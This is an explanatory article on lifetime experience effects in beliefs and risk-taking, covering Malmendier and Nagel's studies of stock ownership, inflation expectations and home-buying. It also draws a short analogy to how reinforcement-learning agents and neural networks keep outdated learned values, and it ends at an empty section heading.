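# Lifetime experience effects on beliefs and risk-taking, and whether trained AI agents show them

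## What is an experience effect?

An experience effect is the lasting influence that living through events has on a person's beliefs or risk-taking, beyond what they would have learned by reading about the same events. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel coined the term in 2011, in work on Americans who grew up during the Great Depression. Researchers have since applied the idea to inflation, housing, unemployment and central banking. A related question is whether what an AI system learns early in training can survive later training that teaches the opposite.

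In a laboratory experiment reported in *Description and experience*, Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016) compared people who had invested through a market crash with people who had only seen it on a graph. Each participant divided an imaginary €100, month by month, between a cash account and a fund that followed fourteen years of real Spanish share prices, with the dates disguised. Their actual pay depended on how the portfolio did. One group invested from the first month, including through a crash of 57%. Another group studied a graph of the same prices and began investing only in month 100. From that point, both groups had seen the same price history and faced identical prices, but the group that had invested through the crash kept 22.4% of its money in shares, compared with 37.1% for the group that had seen it on the graph.

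The crash explains only part of that gap. The groups had different amounts of money at month 100, and when a later experiment matched their starting wealth, the graph group's figure dropped to 30.5%. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from having been in the market at all. People who began investing after the crash, and never learned of it, held 26.9% in shares, only 4.5 points more than the crash group, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The result was clearer in an experiment with a boom in place of the crash. People who had lived through the boom held 24.8% in shares, against 16.2% for those who joined after it. In both experiments, it made almost no difference whether the graph included the crash or boom. A laboratory task of this kind can show that living through price changes affects people differently from reading about them, but it can't show that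 the difference lasts for decades.

### Learning from the record and learning from one's own life

Standard economic models treat the two investors as alike. In her introduction to *The Behavioral Economics Guide 2026*, edited by Samson (2026), Malmendier describes the assumption that if you know the history of share returns, it should not matter whether you lived through a crash or read about it in a textbook. In these models, everyone learns from the same historical record, so people with the same income and wealth should reach the same view.

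An experience effect is whatever difference in people's beliefs or behavior is left after allowing for changed circumstances and new information. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of people who kept working from home after the pandemic. Many had already bought the equipment and learned the software, which is reason enough to continue, so economists need no new theory to explain it. Experience effects are hard to isolate in practice because an event such as a depression also changes people's circumstances by leaving them poorer.

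A small worked example makes the contrast exact. In a companion survey, Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, imagines a share that pays a dividend of 6 in two successive years and then 12. People of different ages estimate the average dividend. They all know the full record, but each counts only the years since they entered the market, with weights that rise in equal steps towards the present. The newcomer has seen only the 12, and estimates 12. Someone with two years of experience gives the 12 twice the weight of the 6, and estimates 10. For someone with three years the sum is

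(3 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 6) / 6 = 9.

An ordinary learner would use the whole record. If that record were a hundred years of 6 followed by the 12, a learner of any age would calculate a plain average of about 6.06. The people in the example disagree even though none of them lacks information. Disagreement also persists over time, because newcomers with short histories replace older people who leave the market.

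Ignoring every year before one's own lifetime is an extreme case that keeps the arithmetic simple. In *Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices*, Nagel (2026) describes the general model as close to Bayesian updating, the textbook rule for revising beliefs from evidence, except that people may give extra weight to data from their own lifetimes.

### Four regularities

Malmendier's two surveys draw the same four regularities from the evidence:

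- Experience effects last for years and often decades.
- Recent experiences weigh more than distant ones (recency weighting), though a large enough shock leaves a trace long afterwards.
- An experience affects choices in its own domain, so that bad years in shares put people off shares and not off bonds.
- Experts show the effects too, even in their own field: the inflation forecasts of US central bankers lean towards the inflation they have lived through.

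Two of these need careful interpretation, and the last also has a stronger version. *New Lessons from Behavioral Economics* (Malmendier and Hamilton, 2024) lists as its fourth feature that learned knowledge has a negligible effect compared with beliefs drawn from experience. The finding about experts does not imply this. A central banker's forecast can be skewed towards her own past experience and still be based mostly on the data available to her.

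Experience effects also look less confined to one domain than they did in 2021. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, surveyed more than 4,000 Dutch households and asked a random subset to recall a personal financial or health misfortune before forecasting inflation. Recalling one's own illness or money trouble conveys no news about prices, yet it raised expected inflation by about one percentage point, on an average of 5.46%. Taubinsky, Butera and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs About the Economy are Excessively Sensitive to Household-Level Shocks*, linked survey answers to Danish administrative records and found that people whose incomes had fallen tended to forecast higher inflation. This link was much stronger than the one between household incomes and actual inflation. The Dutch result concerns what comes to mind at the moment of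 answering, so it does not show that a misfortune affects inflation forecasts for life. But it does suggest that whether an experience in one domain affects beliefs in another depends on which things people associate with each other. Malmendier suspects something similar. She suggests that people might separate shares and bonds less where the markets overlap more, because the two had separate analysts and news coverage in the period behind the original finding.

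### Beliefs, preferences, means and ends

Suppose a woman grew up in a household that kept running out of money, and now has a year's pay in savings, far more than her colleagues do. Her childhood may have changed her beliefs, so that she puts the chance of losing her job this year at 10%, while her colleagues say 5%. Or it may have changed her preferences, so that she also says 5% but would be twice as troubled as they would by being short of money.

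We cannot tell which from her bank balance. In the standard theory of choice, people weigh each outcome by its probability multiplied by how much it matters to them, so a 10% chance of losing her job has the same effect as a 5% chance of a loss that matters twice as much. Malmendier makes this point about markets in general, and argues that the distinction matters less for economic modelling than economists tend to think. But it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to change the woman's mind. Good evidence about how safe her job is would lead her to keep less in the account if she overestimates the danger, but not if she already has the odds right.

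The same account also shows the difference between instrumental and terminal valuation. So far she values the money for what it would pay for if she lost her job. Valuing something for what it leads to is instrumental valuation. Suppose an insurer promises to cover any shortfall for the rest of her life, and she believes the promise completely. If the savings were only a means, she can now spend them. If she keeps adding to the account because she now wants to have it for its own sake, her valuation is terminal.

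The two distinctions are not the same. If she came to mind poverty twice as much, her preferences would have changed, but she would still be saving only as a means to avoid it, and would stop after the insurer's promise. Or she might keep saving after the promise out of habit, because she once worked out that saving was wise and has not reconsidered. Computer science has a precise counterpart to this habit, called a cached value.

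### How an artificial agent learns

If a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 whenever it reaches its charger at the end of the left-hand corridor, then after enough trips it will have stored the number 10 for the action "turn left". This number is a cached value, an estimate of how good an action is that the robot uses without working out the consequences again. Learning such values from past rewards, without a model of how the world works, is called model-free learning.

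Now someone moves the charger to the right-hand corridor. A robot that plans its route on an up-to-date map turns right at once. The model-free robot turns left, finds nothing, and lowers its estimate by a fraction of the gap between what it expected and what it got. Economists call this fraction the gain, and the corresponding setting in machine learning is the learning rate. With a gain of one-tenth, the estimate goes from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, and it takes seven fruitless trips to fall below 5. The stored number is an out-of-date estimate of the left corridor's value as a means of reaching the charger. An onlooker on the third trip might think the robot values the corridor for its own sake, but a terminal valuation of that kind would not fall with each fruitless trip as this estimate does.

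Most current agents use a neural network rather than a table of such numbers. A neural network is a very large formula whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, software runs the network on an example, measures how far the output fell short, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the shortfall, and changes them all slightly. It repeats this over a great many examples. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward for the results of the agent's own actions. Some training programs store past episodes and reuse them, but the finished network retains only the effect of past experience on its weights. It therefore can't go back to the record and weigh it differently, as the investor in the dividend example could in principle.

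Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training, which is usually much shorter, then shapes how they behave. In this stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers, on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and on tasks where software can check the result.

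None of this is living through an event as a Depression child did, so the economists' definition has to be adapted for AI. One fair test would compare two networks trained on the same data in a different order. If the one trained on a lesson first still behaves differently at the end, the information can't explain the difference, because both had all of it. The difference between living through a crash and seeing it on a chart also has a rough counterpart in AI. Training changes a model's weights, whereas a fact that a user types into the conversation does not.

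### Four things "persistence" can mean

A person who sold their shares in a crash and has owned none for thirty years shows persistence, and so does a network whose early behavior survives later training. This persistence can arise in at least four ways, which require different remedies.

An old crash may still affect beliefs because people average over a long past. This need not be a mistake, since a careful statistician would also give the crash some weight. Each good year then reduces that weight a little, so the belief should shift gradually, at a rate one can calculate in advance.

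An experience effect may also persist because the learner never gathers new data. People who have left the stock market have no gains of their own to learn from, and Malmendier asks, without settling the question, whether their pessimism lasts because they experience the good years less closely than investors do. Similarly, if a fault in the left corridor once damaged the robot, its stored value for turning left may be so low that it always turns right, and the value stays low long after an engineer has repaired the fault. The robot can still learn, and a few forced visits to the left corridor would correct the estimate.

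Another possibility is that the ability to learn has declined, so new data have little effect. Malmendier raises this when she asks whether a rule that always favours recent years misses something, since the brain is more plastic early in life. Neural networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that training on new data improves them less than it once would have. Slow change alone is weak evidence of such a decline. In the dividend example, the person with the longest history moved least, from 6 to 9, simply because she had more years to average over. A real decline should cause trouble learning new, unrelated things as well as trouble giving up the old belief.

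Finally, the person's goal may have changed. They know the returns on shares, have recent experience of them, and learn as fast as ever, but they still avoid shares because doing so has become a goal in itself. Better evidence about returns would not lead them to invest again. This is the hardest of the four to establish. A stale cached value or an untested belief produces the same behaviour, so a researcher has to correct the estimate first and then see whether the behaviour changes.

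## Do market losses make people avoid risk for decades?

Malmendier notes that only 13% of Americans who went through the Great Depression as teenagers or young adults owned shares, less than half the rate among later generations. This comparison can't show that the Depression caused the gap, because this generation also differed from later ones in schooling, pensions and much else.

Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*, therefore tested a broader prediction. If living through bad returns puts people off shares, any run of bad years should do it, and the gap in share ownership between old and young should change as their histories change. In the 1960s, older Americans had lived through the Depression while the young had mostly seen good years, so the young should have been relatively keen on shares. By the early 1980s, the young had seen little except the poor returns of the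 1970s, while the old could remember better times, so the gap should have moved the other way. The gap did move that way, and young people's share ownership rose again during the 1990s boom. A revised version published in 2011 uses surveys from 1960 to 2007, and some of its figures differ from those in the 2009 version.

### The surveys and the four measures

The data come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve asks households about their income and assets every three years, and from older surveys that preceded it. The working paper uses 14 surveys between 1964 and 2004. After leaving out households with almost no savings or income, and those whose head was under 25 or over 74, Malmendier and Nagel had 33,600 responses. They measured risk-taking in four ways:

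- how much financial risk people said they would take, on a four-step scale from substantial risk to none at all
- whether the household owned any shares, directly or through a mutual fund
- whether it owned any bonds
- for households with shares, what fraction of their liquid assets (bank deposits, shares, bonds and the like) was in shares.

People's actual holdings are worth examining because what they say about risk may not match what they do. Whether someone owns any shares also depends on the cost and trouble of getting started, but the fraction that existing shareholders keep in shares does not. All four measures mix a person's dislike of risk with their beliefs about returns.

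For each household, Malmendier and Nagel then collected the yearly returns on US shares and ten-year government bonds, after inflation, back to the year the head of the household was born. They used the return on the whole market, whether or not the household had money in it, so household heads of the same age in the same survey all have the same history. The study is therefore about living through bad returns, which may or may not have involved losing one's own money.

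### Weighting a lifetime of returns

A 50-year-old has 49 past years of returns. Estimating a separate effect for each would ask too much of the data, so Malmendier and Nagel combined them into one weighted average. A return from k years ago has a weight proportional to

((age − k) / age)^λ

and dividing by the sum of these terms over all past years makes the weights add up to one. The number λ (lambda) controls how the weight changes with distance in time. If λ is zero, every year since birth counts equally. If it is above zero, recent years count more, and the larger it is, the faster the past fades. If it is below zero, the earliest years count most. The dividend example above, with its weights of 3, 2 and 1, is the case where λ equals 1.

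For a 50-year-old, the return from 30 years ago counts 41% as much as last year's when λ is 1, 31% as much when λ is 1.3, and 7% as much when λ is 3. When λ is −0.2, it counts about 20% more than last year's.

In Malmendier and Nagel's model, the chance of owning shares depends on the weighted average, multiplied by a coefficient β, and on other characteristics. They estimated β and λ together by finding the values that best fitted the survey answers. A positive β means that people with better histories are more likely to own shares. If everyone instead drew on the whole historical record in the same way, β should be close to zero, because people answering the same survey would all have the same record.

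The other characteristics include income, education, race, marriage, children, retirement and pension rights. The model also has a separate control for every age and every survey year, and some versions control for liquid assets. The estimate of λ also depends on when experience is assumed to begin. For share ownership, starting at age 10 instead of at birth lowers λ from 1.16 to 0.38, since there are fewer distant years to discount.

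### How large the effects are

In the working paper, a household at the 10th percentile had experienced share returns of 5.9% a year, and one at the 90th percentile 11.0%. With λ at 1.3, moving from the first to the second raises the chance of owning shares by about 10.6 percentage points in the model without controls for liquid assets, and by 7.7 points in the model with them. The table gives both estimates for all four measures. For bonds, the move is between the 10th and 90th percentiles of experienced bond returns.

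| Measure (2009 working paper) | Average | Effect, no control for liquid assets | Effect, with control | λ without and with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would take no financial risk | 37.0% | −6.2 points | −5.1 points | 1.47, 1.42 |
| Owns shares | 28.5% | +10.6 points | +7.7 points | 1.30, 1.16 |
| Owns bonds | 32.2% | +11.0 points | +8.6 points | 0.60, 0.35 |
| Fraction in shares, among owners | 47.3% | +5.7 points | +5.7 points | 1.55, 1.55 |

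For shares, the published figures are close to those in the working paper. Malmendier gives the published effect on share ownership as 10.2 percentage points, against an average ownership rate of 34.2%, and λ is again 1.3. For bonds, the effect is 11.4 points, against an average of 37.6%. The estimate of λ for bonds rose from 0.6 or less in the working paper to 1.3, so the weight of distant years is less certain for bonds than for shares.

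The 2011 version also includes evidence on expectations, from surveys by UBS and Gallup between 1998 and 2007. People whose experienced return was one percentage point higher expected the market to return 0.5 to 0.6 points more over the next twelve months, and their own portfolios to return 0.6 to 0.7 points more. This suggests that beliefs are at least part of the explanation, though preferences may have changed as well. Malmendier and Nagel found no sign that the effect was weaker among people with a college degree or above-average savings.

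Malmendier and Nagel also compared the experienced returns of the whole adult population with the price of US shares relative to company earnings. From 1946 to 2004 the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.6. This result is interesting but not a strong test, because the United States had only a few long booms and slumps in that time, and a boom raises both share prices and any average that favours recent years. Malmendier and Nagel respond that they had estimated λ from differences between households, without looking at prices, and that other values of λ would have given a much lower correlation.

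### Age, year and year of birth

When comparing generations, it is hard to separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. If 60-year-olds in a 1970 survey own fewer shares than 30-year-olds, the reason could be their age or the fact that they were born in 1910. Looking at 60-year-olds in 1990 doesn't settle the matter, because they were born later but also answered in a different year.

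Any explanation that fits the data can be changed by adding one percentage point of share ownership for each year of a person's age, subtracting one for each calendar year, and adding one for each year later that the person was born. These changes cancel out for every person in the survey, so the new explanation fits exactly as well as the old one, and no amount of data can show which is correct.

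Malmendier and Nagel avoid this problem by replacing the effect of birth year with the effect of the returns each cohort has experienced. These returns rise and fall with the market instead of following a straight line, and they keep changing throughout a cohort's life, so the analysis can include full controls for age and year. The age controls remove any constant difference between old and young, such as greater caution in retirement. The year controls remove whatever affects everyone at once. For example, when share prices rise, the average household has more of its wealth in shares even if nobody has bought any. The estimates then depend on how the gap between age groups changes from one survey to the next.

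Something else might have changed that gap in the same way. For example, one generation might distrust financial markets for reasons unrelated to returns. Malmendier and Nagel therefore added as many controls for birth year as was mathematically possible, so that the estimates depend on changes within each cohort's lifetime. The results for actual shareholdings still held. The coefficient for share ownership rose from 6.3 to 8.3, although its standard error roughly doubled, and the coefficient for the fraction in shares rose from 1.1 to 1.8.

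The other two measures did worse. Malmendier and Nagel could no longer estimate λ for them with any precision, so they fixed it at its earlier value. The bond coefficient barely moved, at 5.9, but its standard error tripled to 4.1. For stated risk aversion, the estimated effect itself nearly disappeared, shrinking from −3.4 to −0.2 with a standard error of about 1. Malmendier and Nagel concede that some other difference between generations could explain what people say about risk.

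The 33,600 responses also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. With 50 ages and 14 surveys, there can be only 700 different stock-market histories, and most of these overlap heavily. Allowing for similarities between people in the same survey or the same cohort made little difference to the standard errors, but all the histories come from one country's market.

New surveys offer a simple check because nobody could have fitted the original model to them. Malmendier has extended the comparison of old and young people to 2019 and reports that the link between their experienced returns and their share ownership has become stronger since the original paper. This is a correlation across 23 surveys, without the full model's controls.

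### Eleven other stock markets

A better test uses countries whose markets crashed and recovered at different times. In *Macroeconomic Experiences and Risk Taking of Euro Area Households*, Ampudia and Ehrmann (2015) applied the same method to more than 58,000 households in eleven euro-area countries, using Malmendier and Nagel's computer code. Share ownership ranged from 3% of households in Greece to 22% in Finland.

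The results were very similar to those in the United States, although returns from distant years had somewhat less influence. Households at the 90th percentile of experienced returns were 11 percentage points more likely to own shares than those at the 10th, and 7 points more likely to say they would take financial risks.

But this study had only one round of the survey available, a weakness the American study does not have. In a single round, a person's age determines their year of birth, so the effects of the two can't be separated within one country. Ampudia and Ehrmann rely on people of the same age having had different experiences in different countries. This works only if age affects investment in much the same way in, say, Portugal and the Netherlands.

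They ran a placebo test that helps with this worry. They gave each cohort in each country the stock-market history of another, randomly chosen country and re-estimated the model. These false histories did not predict who owned shares. If the result from the real histories had come from a general difference between old and young Europeans, the false histories would probably have predicted share ownership to some extent. The study is the closest thing here to a replication, though it shares the original study's assumption that people experience the national market whether or not they invest.

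### Could wealth explain it?

Good returns also make people richer, and richer people own more shares, so experienced returns might reflect wealth that the surveys failed to record. This is a serious concern for share ownership, where controlling for liquid assets lowers the estimate from 10.6 to 7.7 points. It matters less for the fraction that existing shareholders hold in shares. The control leaves that estimate unchanged, and earlier research had also found that changes in wealth have little effect on the fraction.

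Malmendier and Nagel's main reply to the wealth explanation is to compare shares with bonds. If wealth were behind the results, good returns on either asset should encourage people to buy the other, since both make people richer. To test this, they put experienced returns on both assets into the same model. For share ownership, the coefficient was 6.5 on experienced share returns and −0.6 on experienced bond returns. For bond ownership, it was 6.6 on bond returns and −1.7 on share returns. The standard errors were about 1.3 to 1.5, so experienced returns on each asset clearly predict ownership of that asset but have no clear effect on ownership of the other.

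This is a good argument against a general wealth effect on what people own, but it doesn't apply to their stated risk aversion. With both histories in that model, the coefficient on share returns shrinks from −3.4 to −0.9, and neither history has a statistically clear effect. The argument also doesn't rule out inertia. An investor who never trades will have a larger fraction in shares after good years for shares, and this effect is also specific to one asset. Inertia does less to explain why people with better histories are more likely to own any shares at all.

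Controlling for wealth could also hide part of the effect. If a bad experience makes people avoid shares, they may end up poorer as a result, and the control compares them only with people who are equally poor now. It would be better to study people who went through a bad time, or saw one close up, without losing money.

### Finland's depression

Finland in the early 1990s comes close to providing this. The Soviet Union, which had bought about a fifth of Finland's exports, cancelled its trade arrangements without warning in December 1990. A banking and currency crisis added to the damage. Between 1990 and 1993, output fell by 10% and unemployment rose from 3% to 16%. Some workers were hit far harder than others, depending on where they lived and what job they did.

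In *Formative Experiences and Portfolio Choice* (2017), Knüpfer, Rantapuska and Sarvimäki used official registers to follow 838,881 people born between 1950 and 1965 who had jobs at the end of 1990. They grouped these people by region and occupation into 817 local job markets. For each market, they calculated how much more of their time workers spent unemployed in 1991–93 than in the previous four years, and then checked who owned shares in 2005. They controlled for general differences between regions and between occupations, so in effect they tested whether, for example, welders in one region did unusually badly compared with welders elsewhere.

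Workers were 2.8 to 3.6 percentage points less likely to own shares in 2005, when the average ownership rate was 22%, if conditions had worsened by one standard deviation more where they worked (about four extra percentage points of time spent unemployed). Comparing siblings, which removes the effects of shared upbringing, reduced the gap to 2.2 points.

Perhaps cautious people happened to choose jobs that the depression later hit hard. Knüpfer and colleagues checked this by looking at who had reported gains from selling investments before the depression. Workers in the markets that later did worse were half a percentage point less likely to have reported such gains. The difference is not statistically significant, but it isn't negligible, since only 7% of all workers had reported any. The main estimates control for it.

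The depression also left these workers with lower incomes, more unemployment and less wealth in later years. When Knüpfer and colleagues controlled for these differences, the effect on share ownership fell from 2.8 points to 1.2. They warn against reading too much into the smaller number because later wealth is partly a result of the experience.

In their more original test, Knüpfer and colleagues studied people who kept their jobs while others near them suffered. They took workers in the occupations with the least unemployment, such as nurses, priests, judges and air traffic controllers, and tested whether these workers invested differently depending on how badly their neighbours had fared. They did the same for parents and siblings. A one-standard-deviation worsening in these other people's experiences reduced a worker's own investment in risky assets by 0.4 to 0.6 points, without affecting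 the worker's income, employment or wealth. They conclude that at least 11% of the full effect must come from something other than the worker's own finances. They regard this as a lower bound because watching a neighbour lose a job is likely to matter less than losing one's own.

It is hard to say how far above 11% the true share lies. The neighbour result may also arise because people whose neighbours have all given up on shares have fewer people to learn about investing from. They might stay out of the market even if the depression had not affected them directly. The effect was much smaller among people who had moved. When Knüpfer and colleagues compared workers who were in the same local job market in 2005 but had come from different ones, the gap was between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Movers may differ from other people, but the result suggests that much of the effect depends on the surroundings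 people still live in.

The Finnish results also differ from the American ones in which investments were affected. Although the bad experience was in the job market, it reduced ownership of shares, bond funds and derivatives alike. Knüpfer and colleagues had expected this because losing a job isn't tied to any one type of investment. Among people who owned shares, those from badly hit job markets held portfolios no safer than other people's.

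### Crashes in the laboratory

Experimenters can decide who goes through a crash, which removes most of the doubt about whether differences in wealth, age or upbringing explain the results. In *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?* (2018), Safford and colleagues found that participants who experienced a great crash held on average 6% less of their assets in stocks than participants who did not. Lejarraga and colleagues similarly found a small, statistically uncertain gap between people who had invested through a crash and people who joined after it.

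### How long a crash counts

In a short summary of the project, also titled *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel use the estimates from household surveys to forecast how the crash of 2008 would affect share ownership. US shares lost about 36% after inflation that year. Compared with an average year, this lowered the experienced return of a 30-year-old by about 3 percentage points, and that of a 60-year-old by only about 1.5 points, because the older person had lived through more other years. They calculate that share ownership should fall by about 6 points among 30-year-olds, roughly 20% of whom owned shares in 2007, and by about 3 points among 60-year-olds.

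The effect then fades. The 2008 return makes up 6.7% of the 30-year-old's weighted average at first, 3.8% at age 40 and 1.7% at age 60. If share ownership responds in proportion, the original 6-point effect shrinks to about 1.5 points after thirty years. A single bad year therefore has a lasting but small effect, much weaker than the popular picture of a generation that never invests again. The Depression was different because it brought several terrible years close together.

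Even this forecast is partly extrapolated. The American surveys question new households each time, so they don't show the same person avoiding shares for thirty years. The estimate that the effect fades slowly comes from fitting a smooth curve, with λ as its only adjustable parameter, to differences between age groups. The Finnish registers follow the same people, but only for about twelve years after the depression ended.

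A smooth curve may also miss an effect specific to crashes. Ampudia and Ehrmann counted how many years each household had lived through in which share prices fell by more than 20%. Each such year reduced share ownership by 2 percentage points, on top of the reduction from a lower average return. Everyone in the sample had lived through 2008, so differences in the count between people in the same country must come from other crashes, most of them earlier. This suggests that people remember crashes for longer than ordinary bad years. However, the count gives the same weight to a crash in early childhood as to one in middle age, so it can't show how quickly the memory of a crash fades. Ampudia and Ehrmann also found that households in the countries where the 2008 crash was most severe gave much more weight to their most recent experience.

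## How does lived-through inflation shape expectations?

Everyone experiences inflation, including the many people who never own shares. Surveys have asked Americans since the 1950s how fast they expect prices to rise, so economists can study these beliefs directly rather than infer them from what people own. In *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, Malmendier and Nagel (2016) used 57 years of survey answers to test a model in which people give extra weight to inflation they have lived through.

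### How the model learns

The person in the model predicts next quarter's inflation from this quarter's, using a simple rule:

next quarter's inflation = α + φ × this quarter's inflation

The number φ (phi) measures how persistent the person believes inflation to be. If φ is 0, the person thinks today's inflation doesn't help predict next quarter's, and always forecasts the long-run average. If φ is 0.8 and inflation is 5 points above its average, the person expects it to be 4 points above next quarter. The perceived average is α / (1 − φ).

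When the next figure comes in, the person compares it with the forecast and revises α and φ in the direction that would have made the error smaller. How far they revise depends on the gain:

gain = θ / age in quarters

The gain is 1 during the first θ (theta) quarters of life and falls with age after that, so the rule gives no weight to anything from before the person was born. If θ is 1, every quarter since birth counts equally. Recent quarters count more if θ is above 1, and early quarters count more if it is below 1.

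Malmendier and Nagel estimate θ at 3.044. Dividing this by age in quarters gives a gain of 3.0% for a 25-year-old (100 quarters) and 1.1% for a 70-year-old (280 quarters), so the same surprise moves the younger person's estimate 2.8 times as far.

Suppose φ is 0, so that the forecast is just the perceived average, and both people expect 2% when inflation jumps to 10% and stays there. After one quarter, the younger person expects 2.24% and the older one 2.09%. After five years the gap is much wider, with the younger person expecting 5.5% and the older one 3.5%.

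In the full model, people also learn how persistent inflation is, so someone who has seen high inflation last for years will take a new burst of it more seriously. In the 2012 manuscript of the paper, Malmendier and Nagel calculated that the persistence young Americans perceived in 2009 was close to zero, while older Americans still perceived a substantial amount.

The formula for the gain gives past years almost the same weights as the formula for share returns in the previous section if λ is set to roughly θ − 1. The inflation estimate corresponds to a λ of about 2. For a 50-year-old, inflation from 30 years ago counts about 16% as much as last year's, compared with 31% for share returns when λ is 1.3. The point estimates suggest that the weight on past inflation falls faster over time than the weight on past share returns, although the two patterns have the same shape and Malmendier and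 Nagel call them very similar.

### What the Michigan survey shows

The University of Michigan surveys consumers about how much they expect prices to change over the next twelve months. Malmendier and Nagel averaged the answers of respondents aged 25 to 74 by birth cohort and quarter, producing 8,215 averages between 1953 and 2009. They then used US inflation figures going back to 1872 to calculate what each cohort would forecast if it followed the model.

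"Learning from Inflation Experiences" models a stated expectation as a weighted average of a forecast based on experience, with weight β, and a forecast that everyone shares, with weight 1 − β. The shared forecast could come from the news, professional forecasters or the whole historical record. A separate control for each quarter removes it, as the year controls did in the study of shares. The estimate of β is 0.672, with a standard error of 0.076, so when the experience-based forecasts of two cohorts differ by one percentage point, their stated expectations differ by 0.67 points on average.

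Age groups disagreed most around 1980, when their expectations were almost 3 percentage points apart. People under 40 expected the most inflation. They had seen little but high inflation in their adult lives, whereas people over 60 could also remember the modest price rises of the 1950s and 1960s. The gap took until the 1990s to fade. The model accounts for most of the gap, and for the slower changes in which age group expected more inflation.

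That one episode provides much of the variation in the data, which is a reason for some caution. But the model's forecasts, averaged across all ages, follow the average survey answer closely. They could easily have missed it, because Malmendier and Nagel estimated the model only from differences between cohorts, without using the general level of expectations. The average forecast also behaves much like that of a single learner with a fixed gain of 1.8% a quarter, in line with the fixed gains of 1.8% and 2% that macroeconomists had already estimated from aggregate data.

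Differences in what age groups buy do not seem to explain much of their disagreement about inflation. Malmendier and Nagel's results changed little when they controlled for a separate price index for the elderly, and then for petrol prices. But the prices people personally pay do affect their expectations. Malmendier describes a study by Francesco D'Acunto and colleagues, who combined a survey with purchase records from a panel of about 60,000 American households. They sorted households into eight groups by how much their own shopping had gone up in price. The top group expected half a percentage point more inflation than the bottom group, at a time when actual inflation was only about 1%. Prices of things people bought frequently mattered more than prices of things they spent a lot on. The national index in Malmendier and Nagel's model therefore only approximates the inflation each person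 has lived through.

Experience seems to shape expectations about unemployment and general business conditions in a similar way. Rossmann (2019), in *Does experience shape subjective expectations?*, found that people's experience of each predicts their expectations about it, and that recent years again count for more.

### Mortgages and homes

People who expect high inflation have good reason to borrow at a fixed interest rate, because their payments will stay the same while prices and wages go up. An adjustable rate would probably rise with inflation. Malmendier reports that in US household data, cohorts that have experienced more inflation have larger fixed-rate mortgages, after controls for income, wealth and age.

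About 80% of American mortgages have fixed rates, while in most countries the usual long-term mortgage has a variable rate. Botsch and Malmendier (2021), in *The Long Shadows of the Great Inflation*, trace part of this difference to the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. They find that borrowers who have experienced more inflation expect interest rates to rise more. For each extra percentage point of experienced inflation, a borrower will accept an interest rate 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points higher to get a fixed-rate mortgage.

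Even a small difference can change which mortgage a household chooses, because the debt is large. In the 2020 version of the study, Botsch and Malmendier estimate that nearly one in seven households would switch to an adjustable rate if their inflation experiences had no effect on them. These households each pay an extra $8,000 to $16,000 after tax, in year-2000 dollars. The extra money insures them against a return of high inflation, but this insurance turned out to be poor value because inflation stayed low for decades. The dollar figures come from a simulation of what people would otherwise have chosen, so they are less certain than the link between experience and expectations.

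Experienced inflation also seems to affect whether people buy a home. In *Rent or Buy?*, Malmendier and Steiny Wellsjo (2024) find that protection against inflation is one of the main reasons people give for owning a home, especially if they have lived through high inflation. Across 22 European countries, people with more exposure to inflation are more likely to be owners. In the 2020 version, which covered 20 countries, they estimate that the chance of owning a home rises by 19 percentage points when experienced inflation rises by one log point (that is, when it is about 2.7 times as high).

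Countries differ in their taxes, rents and banks, any of which could affect home ownership. Malmendier and Steiny Wellsjo therefore also studied immigrants to the United States, who face the same housing market but grew up with different rates of inflation. Those from high-inflation countries were again more likely to own their homes. The immigrants may also differ in wealth, reasons for moving or how much their families value owning a home. But a general liking for ownership doesn't easily explain why the link between inflation and ownership is strongest in countries where most mortgages have fixed rates. A house bought with a fixed-rate loan protects better against inflation, which raises the house's price but not the loan payments.

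### Who expected the inflation of 2021?

US inflation averaged almost 7% in 2021, after being mostly low for decades. Hardly anyone expected this. Stevanović (2026) notes in *Who Saw It Coming?* that the median forecasts in the main survey of professional forecasters averaged 3.9% over the year.

Older people forecast the inflation of 2021 better than younger people did. Stevanović uses a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which people over 60 had generally expected about half a point more inflation than people under 40. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the official figures, the older group's median forecast was 4% and the younger group's was 3%. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%, the younger group still expected less than 5%, and the gap had peaked at almost 2 points. By 2024 the gap had nearly disappeared.

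Stevanović reads this as support for Malmendier and Nagel's model, because the older group had lived through the 1970s and the younger group caught up once it had lived through high inflation itself. Gennaioli, Leva and colleagues (2024), in *How Inflation Expectations De-Anchor*, see the same pattern as evidence against the model. They find that older people also raised their expectations faster in the UK, the euro area and Japan, even though inflation rose at different times in each. The model gives older people a lower gain, so they should have reacted more slowly. Steeper price rises don't explain the faster reaction, at least in the United States, where the prices of things older people buy had risen less.

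The disagreement is partly about levels versus changes. Experience of the 1970s should leave older people with permanently higher expectations, and the model's weights can be used to estimate roughly how much higher. For someone who was 70 in 2021, the years from 1973 to 1982 receive about 6% of the total weight. If inflation in those years was 6 percentage points above the average for the rest of their life, it raises the average they perceive by nearly 0.4 points and their stated forecast by about a quarter of a point. The 1970s could therefore explain a good part of the half-point gap that existed before 2020, but far less than a 2-point gap.

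Perceived persistence might explain some of the difference. Suppose two people both think inflation averages 2%, and it has just jumped to 8%. A person with a φ of 0.8 will expect it to average 5.5% over the next year, while a person with a φ of 0.2 will expect 2.4%. Neither person has changed their rule, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't depend on the gain. If older Americans still perceived more persistence in 2021, as Malmendier and Nagel calculated for 2009, the model could produce a faster reaction among the old. Stevanović similarly suggests that people who had known only low and stable inflation thought the jump was temporary. In their 2025 draft, however, Gennaioli and colleagues conclude that learning from experience can't account for the sharp rise in expectations, the stronger reaction of the old or the later fall.

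### Selective recall

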